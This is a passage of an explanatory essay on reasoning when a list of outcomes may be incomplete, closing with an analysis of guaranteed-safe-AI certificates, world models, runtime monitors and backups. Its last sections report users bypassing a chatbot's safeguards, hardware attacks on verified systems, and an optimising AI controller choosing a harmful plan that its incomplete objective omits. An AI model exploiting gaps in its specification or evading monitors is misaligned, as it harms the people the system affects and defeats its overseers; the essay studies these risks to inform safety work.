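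Suppose, extending the example, that the only suspects are Phil, Tom and Mary. The report puts 0.7 on {Phil, Tom}, and 0.3 stays on the whole list. If Phil has an alibi, the 0.7 moves to {Tom} and the 0.3 to {Tom, Mary}. If Tom also has an alibi, the 0.3 moves to {Mary}, but the 0.7 no longer supports any suspect. In Glenn Shafer's original version of the theory, the police would rescale the remaining 0.3 to 1, which makes Mary's guilt certain. Smets leaves the 0.7 on the empty set, so the belief that Mary did it is 0.3.

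The degree of belief that the killer is one of the three suspects is also 0.3. A credal set cannot express this, because every member assigns Ω a probability of 1. Belief functions with mass on the empty set therefore seem to avoid the limit of a fixed outcome space.

The 0.7, however, could mean either that the witness was wrong or that the killer is a man who is not on the list. *The Nature of the Unnormalized Beliefs Encountered in the Transferable Belief Model* (Smets, 2013), which dates from 1992, mostly treats mass on the empty set as a measure of contradiction in the evidence. But it also considers a person who can list only the possibilities she can conceive. She implicitly assumes that the truth is on her list, and the mass on the empty set is the belief that the possibilities she missed would have received. *Generalized Evidence Theory* (Deng, 2014) bases a whole theory on this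 open-world reading, in which the empty set stands for whatever lies outside the list.

The open-world reading is hard to apply because a person cannot work out how strongly she would have believed in possibilities she cannot conceive of. In practice, mass on the empty set usually comes from sources that disagree. To combine two sources, an analyst takes each pair of sets, one from each source, and assigns the product of their masses to the outcomes they have in common. Suppose one pressure gauge puts 0.9 on normal, another puts 0.9 on high, and each leaves 0.1 on the whole list. Normal and high have no outcome in common, so 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 goes to the empty set. But the most likely explanation is a broken gauge, and the list of outcomes may be complete. In *Open World Dempster-Shafer Using Complementary Sets*, Skau, Armstrong and colleagues (2023) argue that both Smets and Deng confuse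 conflicting evidence with a missing outcome by using the empty set in this way.

Fioretti (2023), in *Sherlock Holmes Doesn't Play Dice*, argues that evidence which contradicts a person's understanding of causes and effects gives her reason to fear that something she can't imagine may happen, and he takes the amount of conflict as a measure of that fear. He also rejects residual outcomes, which he thinks let people ignore disturbing clues. Conflict is a good reason to check whether a list of outcomes is complete, and a detective with two contradictory witnesses should consider a third explanation. But the amount of conflict is a poor measure of whether an outcome is missing, because a broken gauge can produce conflict when the list is complete, and two working gauges can agree while the vessel has a corroded wall that the list leaves out.

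When a decision is due, Smets's approach also drops the doubt about whether the list is complete. He separates a person's beliefs from the probabilities she bets with, and converts the beliefs into an ordinary probability distribution on the list before calculating expected values. The engineer with 0.81 on the empty set therefore still calculates an expected loss between 0 and 10, as if the pressure had to be normal or high.

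A simpler way to separate conflict from incompleteness in belief functions is to add a residual outcome, called a wildcard and usually written "*", which stands for every unlisted outcome. Sources can put mass on it directly, so a broken gauge is no longer mistaken for a missing outcome. Skau and colleagues object that a wildcard gives no systematic way to add an outcome once someone has identified it, and that it cannot distinguish one missing outcome from several unless the analyst recalculates the masses.

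### "This" and "anything but this"

Their own solution attaches a flag to every set. With the flag "true", the set {normal} means "normal", and with "false" it means "anything but normal", including outcomes nobody has listed. The same claim can then take on a wider meaning when the list grows, as the table shows for the pressure vessel.

| Claim | With the list {normal, high} | After adding rupture |
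|---|---|---|
| Normal | normal | normal |
| Anything but normal | high | high or rupture |
| Normal or high | normal or high | normal or high |
| Anything at all | normal or high | normal, high or rupture |
| Anything but normal or high | nothing | rupture |
| Nothing | nothing | nothing |

On the original list, "normal or high" and "anything at all" are equivalent, and both look like complete ignorance. Adding rupture shows that only "anything at all" was uninformative, because "normal or high" implied that the list was complete. A vacuous credal set always implies this about its own list. "Nothing" and "anything but normal or high" both rule out every outcome on the original list, but a new outcome such as rupture can satisfy only the second, since "nothing" is a contradiction whatever is added.

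Skau and colleagues demonstrate the method with two made-up sources. One source knows about outcomes A and B, and the other knows about B and C:

| First source | Mass | Second source | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything at all | 0.3 | Anything but B | 0.4 |
| Anything but A | 0.4 | C | 0.3 |
| Anything but B | 0.2 | B or C | 0.2 |
| A or B | 0.1 | Anything but B or C | 0.1 |

The analyst combines them by multiplying masses as before. "A or B" contradicts "C", so "nothing" gets a mass of 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03. "Anything but A" is compatible with "anything but B or C", and together they imply "anything but A, B or C", which gets a mass of 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. Smets's method would put all 0.07 on the empty set. With the flags, the analyst can see that 0.03 comes from conflict and 0.04 from evidence for a missing outcome.

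The 0.04 is only the belief that the outcome is unlisted. The plausibility of an unlisted outcome is 0.45, the total mass of all claims with a "false" flag in the combined evidence. This total includes claims such as "anything but B", which also allow for unlisted outcomes. The evidence therefore supports a range of 0.04 to 0.45, and the upper end is the one that matters for a safety guarantee.

In a test with real data, Skau and colleagues used measurements of 150 irises, 50 from each of three species: Setosa, Versicolor and Virginica. They trained a separate classifier for each species on 30 flowers of that species alone, and kept the other 20 for testing. Each classifier only determined whether a flower belonged to its species. A positive result put a mass of 1 on that species, and a negative result put it on "anything but" that species.

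They first combined the Versicolor and Virginica classifiers, as if nobody had heard of Setosa:

| True species | Correct | Wrong species | Claimed by both | Claimed by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versicolor | 15 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Virginica | 18 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Setosa | – | 0 | 0 | 20 |

All 20 Setosa flowers were first assigned to "anything but Versicolor or Virginica". When Skau and colleagues added the Setosa classifier, those 20 moved to Setosa without any need to recalculate the earlier results. This is an advantage over the wildcard. But three flowers still matched no species, even though the list was now complete, because the classifiers for their own species had failed to recognise them. Skau and colleagues acknowledge that mass left over in this way may mean either that an outcome is missing or that a classifier is poor.

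The result also depends on how they translated a no. They treated it as evidence against the species because the training and test flowers came from the same source. They note that someone without that assurance could translate a no as "anything at all". Two noes would then provide no evidence of a missing outcome, so the Setosa flowers would not reveal a third species.

Skau and colleagues' other test used a satellite image of Anchorage, Alaska, from August 2021. Different materials reflect different wavelengths, so an index calculated as the difference between two bands of light, divided by their sum, can indicate what is on the ground. One index detects water and another detects vegetation. After the researchers combined the two, large areas had a high mass on "anything but water or vegetation". They then added an index for snow or water. This left the masses for water and vegetation almost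 unchanged and assigned part of the unexplained area to snow. The rest stayed unexplained, and they suggest it might be towns, rocks or minerals.

The satellite test is more an illustration than a measurement, since the paper checks the results against a colour photograph and reports no error rate. The snow index can also respond to clouds, so a new label can absorb unexplained mass even when it is the wrong one.

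In a later guide, *Open World Dempster-Shafer Theory/The Transferable Belief Model with Intervals* (Skau, Bowers and colleagues, 2025), the method no longer allows any mass on "nothing". The guide applies it to a well-known puzzle by Lotfi Zadeh. Alice forecasts rain and Bob forecasts snow, each with a small chance of hail. Under the usual rule with rescaling, hail becomes certain, although both thought it unlikely. In the open version, Alice rules out hail, Bob rules out rain, and each puts 0.9 on ruling out snow as well. Combining their judgments puts 0.99 on a type of weather that neither has considered.

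That answer is more sensible than hail, but it comes from rewriting the forecasts. "Rain" now means "anything but snow and hail", which Alice might not have meant. So the analyst's choice of flags largely determines whether a disagreement counts as a conflict or as a missing outcome.

The combined forecast also contains no information about what the unconsidered weather is. Sleet has a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1, as does any other unlisted type. A decision maker who wants a single betting probability has to choose a list of outcomes first, and the probability depends on that list. In one of the guide's examples, the evidence puts 0.4 on rain and 0.6 on "anything but snow". If she spreads each mass evenly over the outcomes it allows, rain gets 0.7 with the list {rain, snow, hail} but 0.6 if the list also includes sleet.

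Like a residual outcome, flags would not reveal corrosion, because a corroded wall would never make an accurate pressure gauge's reading support "anything but normal or high". Once someone has named the wall's condition, belief-function users can pair each pressure with a vacuous claim about the wall, much as the engineer did with the natural extension.

### Keeping the odds when the list grows

Suppose the engineer has a single distribution, with a probability of 0.8 for normal pressure and 0.2 for high pressure, and then learns that the vessel can rupture. She cannot use conditional probability to update her beliefs, because it only removes possibilities. Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, propose that when new possibilities appear, she should keep the ratios between the probabilities of the old ones.

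Karni and Vierø derive the rule from preferences. Before she hears about rupture, the engineer is indifferent between a ticket that pays 1 at normal pressure and a ticket that pays 4 at high pressure, since both have an expected value of 0.8. Neither ticket pays anything if the vessel ruptures. Under their main axiom, her ranking of two options that differ only on the old outcomes must stay the same after she learns of rupture. She must therefore remain indifferent, so normal pressure is still four times as probable as high pressure. If she gives rupture a probability of 0.05, she has 0.95 left for the old outcomes, which gives 0.76 for normal pressure and 0.19 for high pressure.

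Another axiom requires that a discovery not change her attitude to risk, as shown by her choices between lotteries with known odds. Schipper (2025), in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, reports that an experiment he ran with a colleague did not reject this axiom, although the participants discovered only additional lottery prizes.

In Karni and Vierø's model, a state specifies what each available action would lead to. With two actions and two possible results, there are 2² = 4 states. Discovering a third result adds five states, for a total of 3² = 9, which is an expansion. Discovering a third action instead splits each old state in two, for a total of 2³ = 8, which is a refinement. Their examples include a new result, syphilis, which Europeans had not counted among the possible consequences of sex, and a new action, the nuclear chain reaction, which could produce electricity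 and explosions.

The rule is stricter for a refinement. When the engineer splits each pressure according to the condition of the wall, normal and high pressure still cover every case. Their probabilities must still sum to 1, so keeping their ratio keeps them at 0.8 and 0.2. In an expansion, the old probabilities all shrink by the same factor, which the rule does not determine.

Karni and Vierø acknowledge that their model is "silent" about the probability of the new events, but reply that ordinary Bayesian theory does not explain where a person's first probabilities come from either. This is a fair defence of the rule as a standard of consistency, but the engineer still has no figure for rupture. She could even give it a probability of 0 without breaking the ratio rule. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025), which applies the rule to contracts, therefore adds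 a separate condition called wariness, which requires a person who discovers new possibilities to give at least some of them a positive probability.

### When the odds should change

A discovery sometimes brings evidence about the old outcomes. Suppose the inspector explains that corrosion can block the inlet of the pressure gauge, so that it reads "normal" when the pressure is high. Some of the days the engineer recorded as normal were then probably high-pressure days, and she should change the ratio. *Unforeseen Evidence* (Piermont, 2019) describes a revision that allows for this, in which the person extends her probabilities to the larger space and then conditions on what the discovery taught her. The ratio rule is the special case in which the second step changes nothing. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) generalise the original model in a related way by letting a discovery rule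 out some of the old states.

The source of the announcement can also matter. An inspector who sells wall inspections has a reason to mention corrosion even if it is unlikely. *Rationalizable Screening* addresses this by applying the ratio rule only to possibilities that the listener cannot rule out once she is aware of them.

Schipper raises a more basic doubt about why a person who has just found that her list was defective should trust the odds she based on it. He considers the rule more plausible for ordinary discoveries than for ones that transform her understanding. Whether she should trust the odds seems to depend on where they came from. If the engineer counted normal and high readings with a reliable gauge, learning about rupture gives her no reason to revise the count. But the odds are much less secure if she derived them from a theory of how the vessel works, and that theory implied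 it could not rupture.

People may not follow the rule for refinements either. Karni and Vierø contrast their model with one by David Ahn and Haluk Ergin, in which the probabilities of an event's parts can add up to more than the event's probability before it was divided. Similarly, in the fault-tree experiments, splitting a branch in two made its problems seem more important. The ratio rule is a proposal for how people should revise their beliefs, and an engineer who revises hers by intuition may well depart from it.

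### The ratio rule for a credal set

The rule extends naturally to a credal set if one applies it to each member. Suppose a person's odds of a to b are between 1 and 2. On the list {a, b}, the probability of a is then between 1/2 and 2/3. When she discovers c, she can give it any probability t and divide the remaining 1 − t between a and b at the old odds. If she places no limit on t, her new credal set contains every distribution with

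p(b) ≤ p(a) ≤ 2p(b).

This set is a triangle whose corners give (a, b, c) the probabilities (1/2, 1/2, 0), (2/3, 1/3, 0) and (0, 0, 1). She has kept everything she knew about a and b relative to each other, since the odds of a to b are still between 1 and 2 wherever they are defined. But this doesn't limit the probability of c, which ranges from 0 to 1. The range for a has widened from 1/2–2/3 to 0–2/3, and b now ranges from 0 to 1/2.

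After the discovery of rupture, the vessel's upper expected loss is the residual bound with t in place of ε. The engineer can therefore use the rule to apply a limit on the probability of rupture, but not to find one.

If the engineer already had a residual outcome, the probability of rupture would come out of that outcome's share. In Schipper's urn example, red has probability 1/2, blue 1/4 and "a new colour" 1/4. When a green ball appears, red and blue keep their probabilities, and the last 1/4 is divided between green and colours still unknown. Likewise, if the engineer had capped her residual at 0.01, she could give rupture a probability of at most 0.01. The cap would be useful only if it had been right before she thought of rupture.

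### Definite before, imprecise after

Many people who have just discovered a possibility have well-founded odds for the old outcomes but almost no idea how likely the new ones are. Dominiak and Tserenjigmid (2022), in *Ambiguity under growing awareness*, model someone who starts with a single distribution and may have a set of distributions after a discovery. The old states still have definite probabilities, in the same ratios as before, and only the new states can be ambiguous. The person then judges each option by its lowest expected payoff under any distribution in the set.

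Suppose the engineer discovers both rupture, with a loss of 1,000, and a slow leak, with a loss of 50. She now gives normal pressure 0.72 and high pressure 0.18, keeping their ratio at 4 to 1. She doesn't know how to divide the remaining 0.1 between the two new outcomes. High pressure adds 1.8 to her expected loss and the new outcomes add between 5 and 100, so she acts on the worst-case total of 101.8.

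The old probabilities fix the total for the new outcomes, because all the probabilities must sum to 1. If rupture were the only new outcome, its probability would be exactly 0.1, without ambiguity. The requirement therefore best fits a person who knows how often something new happens but not what it will be. It does not fit an engineer who has no idea how probable rupture is, because her uncertainty about rupture also makes the probabilities of normal and high pressure uncertain.

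This difficulty does not arise with a refinement, because the engineer can keep 0.8 for normal pressure and be unsure how much of that probability to assign to a corroded wall. *Pessimism and optimism towards new discoveries* (2021) models this case by adding a degree of confidence for each old state that the person has learned to divide. In both models imprecision follows a discovery, whereas in the coherent multiple priors model the credal set shrinks as awareness grows.

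Karni and Vierø describe a model by Asen Kochov in which a person knows that her picture of the world may be incomplete. Her beliefs are a set of distributions from the start, and she updates them as the picture becomes more precise. This is perhaps the most natural use of a credal set for someone who suspects that something is missing, but the set can still be too narrow if more is missing than she suspects.

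Schipper's own proposal allows a person to abandon her original distribution. She gives each candidate distribution a second-order probability, which measures her confidence in it, and acts on the candidate with the highest one. After a discovery, each candidate can have several extensions to the larger space. The second-order probabilities of a candidate's extensions must add up to that candidate's earlier second-order probability. She then picks the extension with the highest second-order probability among all the candidates' extensions.

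This can raise the engineer's probability of a pump failure even though she has learned nothing that makes a failure more likely. Suppose she has a confidence of 0.9 in a distribution that gives a failure a probability of 1/2, and 0.1 in one that gives it 2/3. She acts on the first. Then she becomes aware of a new variable, such as the hardness of the cooling water. If the first distribution has ten equally credible extensions to the new variable, each gets a confidence of 0.09. If the second has only one, that extension keeps the whole 0.1, so she now acts on it and her probability of a failure rises to 2/3.

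Schipper presents such cases as either a criticism of the ratio rule or a generalisation of it. The jump comes from acting on the single most credible distribution, and it depends on how finely she divides the extensions. If she averaged over all the candidates instead, the probability of a pump failure would be 0.9 × 1/2 + 0.1 × 2/3, or about 0.52, before and after the discovery. With a credal set containing both candidates, the probability would range from 1/2 to 2/3 throughout.

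### Possibilities that leave questions open

The rules for revising probabilities compare a person's list of outcomes before and after a discovery. Other models describe her unawareness before the discovery. Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini showed in 1998 that, under some plausible axioms, an ordinary state space cannot represent unawareness.

Holliday's *A partial-state space model of unawareness* (2024) avoids this result by slightly weakening one of the axioms. The model consists of partial possibilities, which need not settle every question. For example, one possibility settles that Ann plays up in a game but leaves open what Bob plays. Two others refine it, one in which Bob plays left and one in which he plays right.

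For the vessel, "high pressure" can be a possibility that leaves open whether the wall is corroded. "High pressure with a sound wall" and "high pressure with a corroded wall" refine it. A possibility counts as "not corroded" only if none of its refinements has a corroded wall, so plain "high pressure" is neither "corroded" nor "not corroded". The engineer can be aware of plain "high pressure" without being aware of either refinement. Roughly, she is aware of corrosion only if, for every possibility she is aware of, she can also conceive of the versions with and without corrosion.

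On this definition, someone who is unaware of corrosion is also unaware of its absence, which distinguishes unawareness from a probability of 0. As Schipper points out, a person who gives an event probability 0 would bet everything she owns against it. A person who has never thought of corrosion has no opinion on a bet either way.

Holliday's model also separates unawareness from overconfidence. Many earlier models defined a person as unaware of something if she does not know it and does not know that she does not know it. An investor who wrongly thinks he knows that a firm is profitable would then count as unaware of its profitability, which is absurd. In Holliday's model, he can be aware of the firm's profitability but mistaken about it, perhaps because he is unaware of a sophisticated type of fraud that his checks did not rule out.

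Partial possibilities suit corrosion better than rupture. Holliday assumes that anyone aware of an event is also aware of its opposite, and that anyone aware of two events is also aware of both happening together. The engineer is aware of normal pressure and of high pressure, so she must also be aware of "not normal" and "not high", and therefore of "neither normal nor high". If rupture is the only other outcome, she counts as aware of it even if she has never thought of a vessel bursting. Holliday can accept this because his model concerns events, and a person can be aware of an event under any description she understands. In effect, the model gives everyone a catch-all, and they can be unaware only of distinctions within it.

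The model describes unawareness from the outside. The modeler has to include the corroded wall to show that the engineer has not thought of it, so the engineer could not build the model herself. The model also has no probabilities yet. Holliday only sketches how to add them and leaves the rest for future work.

### Before anyone makes the discovery

Suppose two engineers at different plants have the same list of outcomes, the same records and the same credal set. The missing outcome is a small leak with a loss of 50 at one plant and an explosion with a loss of 1,000,000 at the other. Until one of these happens or somebody names it, both engineers have the same information, so they will calculate the same figures, whether they use flags, the ratio rule or a set of distributions. Any upper bound high enough to cover the explosion must come from an assumption about the largest possible loss,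 as with the residual outcome.

A person who knows that her list of outcomes is open can still limit her commitments. If the engineer sells insurance by the day instead of by the year, she can raise her price the day after an inspector mentions corrosion. But if she first learns of the corrosion from a rupture, she has already sold that day's cover at the old price.

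## What can a safety guarantee for an AI system claim if its world model may lack a variable?

Someone who certifies an AI system before it goes into use has to commit in advance, unlike an insurer who sells cover by the day and can raise her price after each discovery. Some researchers want such certificates to rest on mathematical proof. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of methods with three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier is a procedure that proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or bounds the probability that it doesn't.

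Suppose a company lets an AI controller run the pressure vessel. The world model gives probabilities for tomorrow's pressure at each setting of the pump and valves. The specification limits the probability of an explosion to one in a million, and the verifier uses the world model to check whether the controller meets this limit. Dalrymple and colleagues prefer this to testing alone because testers can miss serious failures. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before release, but users bypassed its safeguards within a day.

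### The completeness condition

Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover "all potential future effects" of the system and its environment that are relevant to the specification. The engineer can leave out details such as the colour of the vessel's paint, but she has to include everything that could affect whether the controller meets the specification.

A credal set inside the model cannot show whether the designer has left out a variable. In the formal definition, the designer first fixes a set of states and a set of observations. For each state and action, the world model returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and observation, which may be a credal set. However wide a credal set is, it assumes that the designer's list of states and observations is complete.

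A narrower specification makes the condition easier to meet. If the specification only requires pressure to be high on at most 30% of days, the engineer can leave out anything that doesn't affect the pressure. The proof may then be correct even if the vessel leaks solvent into the groundwater, because the specification doesn't cover leaks.

Safety engineers faced this problem before anyone proposed guaranteed safe AI. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, discuss a car's automatic emergency brake, which has to work in an environment that nobody can fully specify. They use the term "ontological" uncertainty for the gaps that unknown conditions leave in a specification. They point out that safety certification requires a complete and correct specification before a system operates, and argue that this requirement no longer fits AI systems.

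Specialists in imprecise probability make the same assumption in their work on AI safety. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove that a robot serving an imperfectly rational person will stay under her supervision only if it represents its uncertainty about what she wants. They assume that the states of the world are "mutually exclusive and exhaustive". In their example, a shop must decide whether to refund a customer, and the states specify the price of the product, whether it works and whether the customer is honest. If the product is a battery that could catch fire in the post, a robot that asks the customer to send it back may cause a fire, however uncertain it is about the shop's preferences, because none of the states includes fire.

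### Sets of behaviours and deliberate exaggeration

People are hard to model both accurately and in a form that others can check. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest modelling each person with a set of possible behaviours and proving that the system is safe for all of them. Suppose a self-driving car takes 2 seconds to stop, and its model lets pedestrians move in any direction at up to 3 metres per second. The car must allow for a pedestrian moving 6 metres while it brakes. The proof holds whether the pedestrian is drunk, chasing a dog or looking at a phone, so the set covers these missing variables without naming them. It does not cover someone on an electric scooter, who at 7 metres per second would travel 14 metres in that time.

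The completeness condition also calls for over-approximation where feasible, which means letting the model include more than can really happen. If the designers raise the speed limit for pedestrians to 10 metres per second, the proof covers the scooter even if they do not know that scooters exist. Over-approximation can cover a missing outcome that lies further along a scale already in the model. It also makes the car more cautious, since the car now has to allow for 20 metres of movement and may be unable to use a busy street. But widening the range of speeds cannot cover harm to people from the car's exhaust in a closed car park, because the model contains only positions and speeds.

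The most demanding option that Dalrymple and colleagues list drops the world model and requires the specification to hold in every possible world. For example, an engineer might prove that the controller never opens a valve more than 40%, whatever the gauge reads. No missing variable in the vessel can make this false, but whether 40% is safe depends on the vessel. As Dalrymple and colleagues note, without a world model one can verify only how a system's outputs depend on its inputs, and many safety specifications concern the effects of those outputs.

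Even a claim about a system's outputs depends on the computer that runs it. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. For example, repeatedly reading one row of memory cells can change the contents of neighbouring rows, but a proof about a program usually assumes that memory keeps its contents.

### Sound abstraction

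A designer can also start from a detailed description of the world and prove that a simpler model leaves out nothing important. Let X be the set of detailed states and f the rule by which they change. A sound abstraction consists of a smaller set of states A, a relation a that matches each state in X with one or more states in A, and a rule g for how the states in A change. Dalrymple and colleagues write the condition as

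f ∘ a ⪯ a ∘ g,

which here reads from left to right. Roughly, if one lets the detailed system take a step and then translates the result into the simpler terms, the result must be something the simple model allows when one translates first and then takes the step.

For the vessel, let X record the pressure and the condition of the wall, and let A record only the pressure. Suppose the probability of high pressure tomorrow is 0.1 with a sound wall and 0.3 with a corroded one. A simple model whose set of distributions covers every probability from 0.1 to 0.3 is a sound abstraction, and its bounds on pressure are correct even though it omits the wall. A simple model that uses only 0.2 is not sound. If a corroded vessel can leak at normal pressure, the engineer must also count "normal" as a possibly unsafe state.

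To check any of this, she has to compare the two models for every state in X. If X contains only pressure and temperature, she can prove the simple model sound relative to X and still be wrong about the vessel, because soundness guards against losing a variable between X and A, but not against leaving one out of X.

Dalrymple and colleagues' most ambitious suggestion is to use the basic laws of physics for X. Of their proposals, this comes closest to covering variables that nobody has named. Corrosion is a chemical process, so a full physical description of the steel includes it even if the engineer has never heard of it.

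But the laws of physics do not tell her what state the steel is in. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in medicine, because whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone. If the engineer allows every arrangement of atoms that fits her gauge readings, the vessel will explode tomorrow in some of them, and her bound is as useless as in Savage's grand world. She has to measure the wall to narrow the possibilities, and she needs a reason to look at it. The calculations would also be enormous, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest building the model in layers, as scientists do when they treat a fluid as molecules and molecules as atoms.

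They also suggest, more practically, that language models could write the world model as a computer program for experts to check. A language model trained on engineering texts would probably include corrosion, even if the engineer had forgotten it. This helps with variables that somebody has already written about, which may be most of those that matter for a pressure vessel. It helps less with a new technology, whose ways of failing nobody has described yet.

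### Checking the model while the system runs

Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitoring an AI system in use and switching it off, or switching to a backup, if there are signs that the world model is inaccurate. An outcome missing from the model, such as rupture, can set off an alarm at once, but by then it has already happened.

A monitor can detect a missing variable only if the variable changes something the monitor observes. Suppose the model says the probability of high pressure is at most 0.3, but corrosion, which the model omits, raises it to 0.4. If the engineer accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of noticing the change, she needs about 140 days of readings.

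*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 163 works on the safety of learned world models. One experiment it describes used differences between predictions and observations to detect unexpected forces on a quadcopter. The survey adds that such a difference doesn't identify its cause, which could be a faulty sensor, a changed environment or an attack, and that small differences "are not proof of safety". The experiment tested only whether the monitor detected a problem, not whether the aircraft could then recover.

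Recovery requires a safe alternative, since a self-driving car, for example, cannot just switch off its controller at speed. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want a backup that can bring the car to a safe state and whose world model makes weaker assumptions. If both world models lack the same variable, the backup may fail when it is needed. Wang and colleagues warn of a similar risk when a monitor shares sensors with the system it checks.

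### How probable is an error in the model?

Dalrymple and colleagues reply to doubts about accuracy that a designer can include the chance of error in the guarantee. A footnote gives a simple case. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a proof shows that the system is safe in the model for n steps, then the system is safe in the real world with probability at least

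(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε = 0.001 and n = 1,000, this is about 0.37. Reaching 0.99 over 1,000 steps requires an ε of about 0.00001. A controller that acts once a second for a year takes about 31.5 million steps, so the same confidence requires an ε of about one in three billion. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest certifying a system for a limited period and verifying it again before it continues, which keeps n small.

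The formula requires the probability of error at each step to be at most ε, given that the model has been right so far. Suppose the engineer knows only that each step, considered alone, has an error probability of at most 0.001. Every run of 1,000 steps might then contain exactly one error, equally likely to fall at any step, and the guaranteed probability of safety would be 0.

The formula suits errors that arise afresh at each step, such as bursts of sensor noise, but a missing variable is usually missing at every step. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the model is wrong from the start because it lacks a variable, and that it is otherwise always right. The chance that it stays right for 1,000 steps is then 0.9. The first step alone has an error probability of 0.1, so ε must be 0.1, and the formula gives a lower bound of 0.9¹⁰⁰⁰, which is valid but too close to 0 to be useful. The engineer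 needs the probability that a relevant variable is missing, which serves the same purpose as the limit on a residual outcome.

Testing the model gives only weak evidence that ε is small. If it makes no errors in 1,000 independent test steps, the engineer can rule out, at 95% confidence, only values of ε above about 0.003. With ε at 0.003, the chance of getting through the next 1,000 steps without an error is 5%. To show with the same confidence that ε is at most 0.00001, she needs about 300,000 test steps without an error, and she can count only the errors that show up in her records.

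A record of how often earlier world models lacked a relevant variable would be better evidence, as earlier lists of accidents were for the residual outcome. Suppose inspectors followed 200 certified systems for years and found that none of the systems' world models had lacked a relevant variable. The imprecise Dirichlet model with s = 2 would then give an upper probability of 2/202, or about 0.01, that the next model lacks one. This assumes that the next system resembles the earlier ones, which is doubtful for a more capable AI system. Dalrymple and colleagues say that designers should expect powerful AI to create unprecedented situations. They also give a smaller example: drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they are used to them, which would make a safety record from before the change less reliable.

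### Why optimisation makes an omission worse

An error rate measured in ordinary operation can also underestimate how often an AI system that searches for the best plan will err. Suppose a proof correctly shows that 1,000 operating plans all keep the vessel's pressure within its limit, but 10 of those plans use an additive that raises output and slowly corrodes the wall. An operator who picks a plan at random gets a corrosive one 1% of the time. If the additive makes those 10 plans the most productive, a controller that maximises output picks one of them every time.

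Wang and colleagues describe the same effect for errors in a model's predictions, because a search favours the actions with the best predicted results, including those that look good only because of an error. They also report an experiment in which researchers altered a model of a pole balanced on a moving cart. The altered model predicted recorded data as well as the original did, but a controller that relied on it performed much worse. Good average predictions are therefore weak evidence that a model is safe to optimise against.

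Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved an early general result about optimising an objective that omits something a person cares about. In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. The attributes compete for limited resources, so once those are fully used, she can have more of one attribute only by giving up some of another. She gives a robot a fixed objective that depends on fewer than L of the attributes, and the robot pursues it as far as possible.

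Their first theorem states that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in its objective, so the state would not be final.

One of their examples is a service that recommends content. The designer wants the largest possible sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. The squares of these four values can add up to at most 100. Suppose none can fall below 0 and the service starts at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16. If the robot's objective includes only revenue and engagement, it may first pass through 5, 5, 5 and 5, which gives the best possible total of 20, and someone who evaluated the service at that point would call it a success. It then continues to about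 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0, for a total of 14.1, which is lower than at the start.

The loss here is modest because diversity and well-being cannot fall below 0. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem covers cases where omitted attributes can fall much further. It assumes that, for every level of utility, the achievable states at least that good form a closed and bounded set. This assumption fails if, for example, ever-larger amounts of one attribute can make up for ever-larger losses in another. When it holds, fully optimising any incomplete objective pushes the person's utility below any given level, provided an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

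These theorems concern attributes missing from an objective, but a variable missing from the world model has a similar effect, because nobody can write a specification about it. The theorems do not apply to omitted attributes that do not compete with the included ones, such as the colour of the paint. They also assume that the system fully optimises an objective that never changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the person can gain if she revises the objective at intervals or if the objective can refer to the full state of the world. But she has to notice that something is going wrong before she can revise the objective, and referring to the full state requires a description of it.

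Dalrymple and colleagues offer partial protection by requiring a safety specification that the system can fully satisfy. Once the probability of high pressure is below its limit, the controller gains nothing by reducing it further. But the controller may still be maximising output, which is enough to make it choose the additive.

Later work suggests that small mistakes in an objective can be as serious as omissions. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which a robot gets a small reward for reaching a useful intermediate stage. If it maximises its average reward, it stays there instead of going on to the real goal. The paper also gives the conditions under which this happens. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper among several that discuss limiting how strongly an AI system optimises. For the vessel, the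 company could have the controller choose at random among all plans with acceptable output, which would make a corrosive plan less likely.

### Does every safety strategy have this problem?

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate the objection that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. They reply that any strategy for making AI safe depends on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model "simply makes these assumptions explicit".

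This is a good reply as far as the listed variables go. If the company publishes a world model with pressure and temperature in it, an inspector can read the list and ask about the wall. She could not do that with a controller whose designers never wrote down their assumptions. But the list does not show which variables are missing. Only a reader who already knows about corrosion can see that it was left out, so publishing the model helps most when many people with different experience read it.

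Every strategy needs assumptions, but different strategies can need different ones. Testing a real vessel for a year exposes the controller to whatever is wrong with the wall, including problems the tester hasn't thought of. The tester has to assume that next year will be like this one, an assumption the proof may not need. A test and a proof can therefore make up for some of each other's weaknesses, and Dalrymple and colleagues recommend a portfolio of methods.

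They also argue that if an AI system is dangerous because it can reliably carry out complicated plans, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible.

 

The conclusion is weaker than it looks. A plan can succeed if the planner has an accurate model of the few things the plan depends on, even if the planner knows nothing about the side effects. A burglar needs to understand the lock, but not the wiring he damages on the way in. Even if the AI system has an accurate model of the vessel, the people who wrote the certificate may have used a different model.

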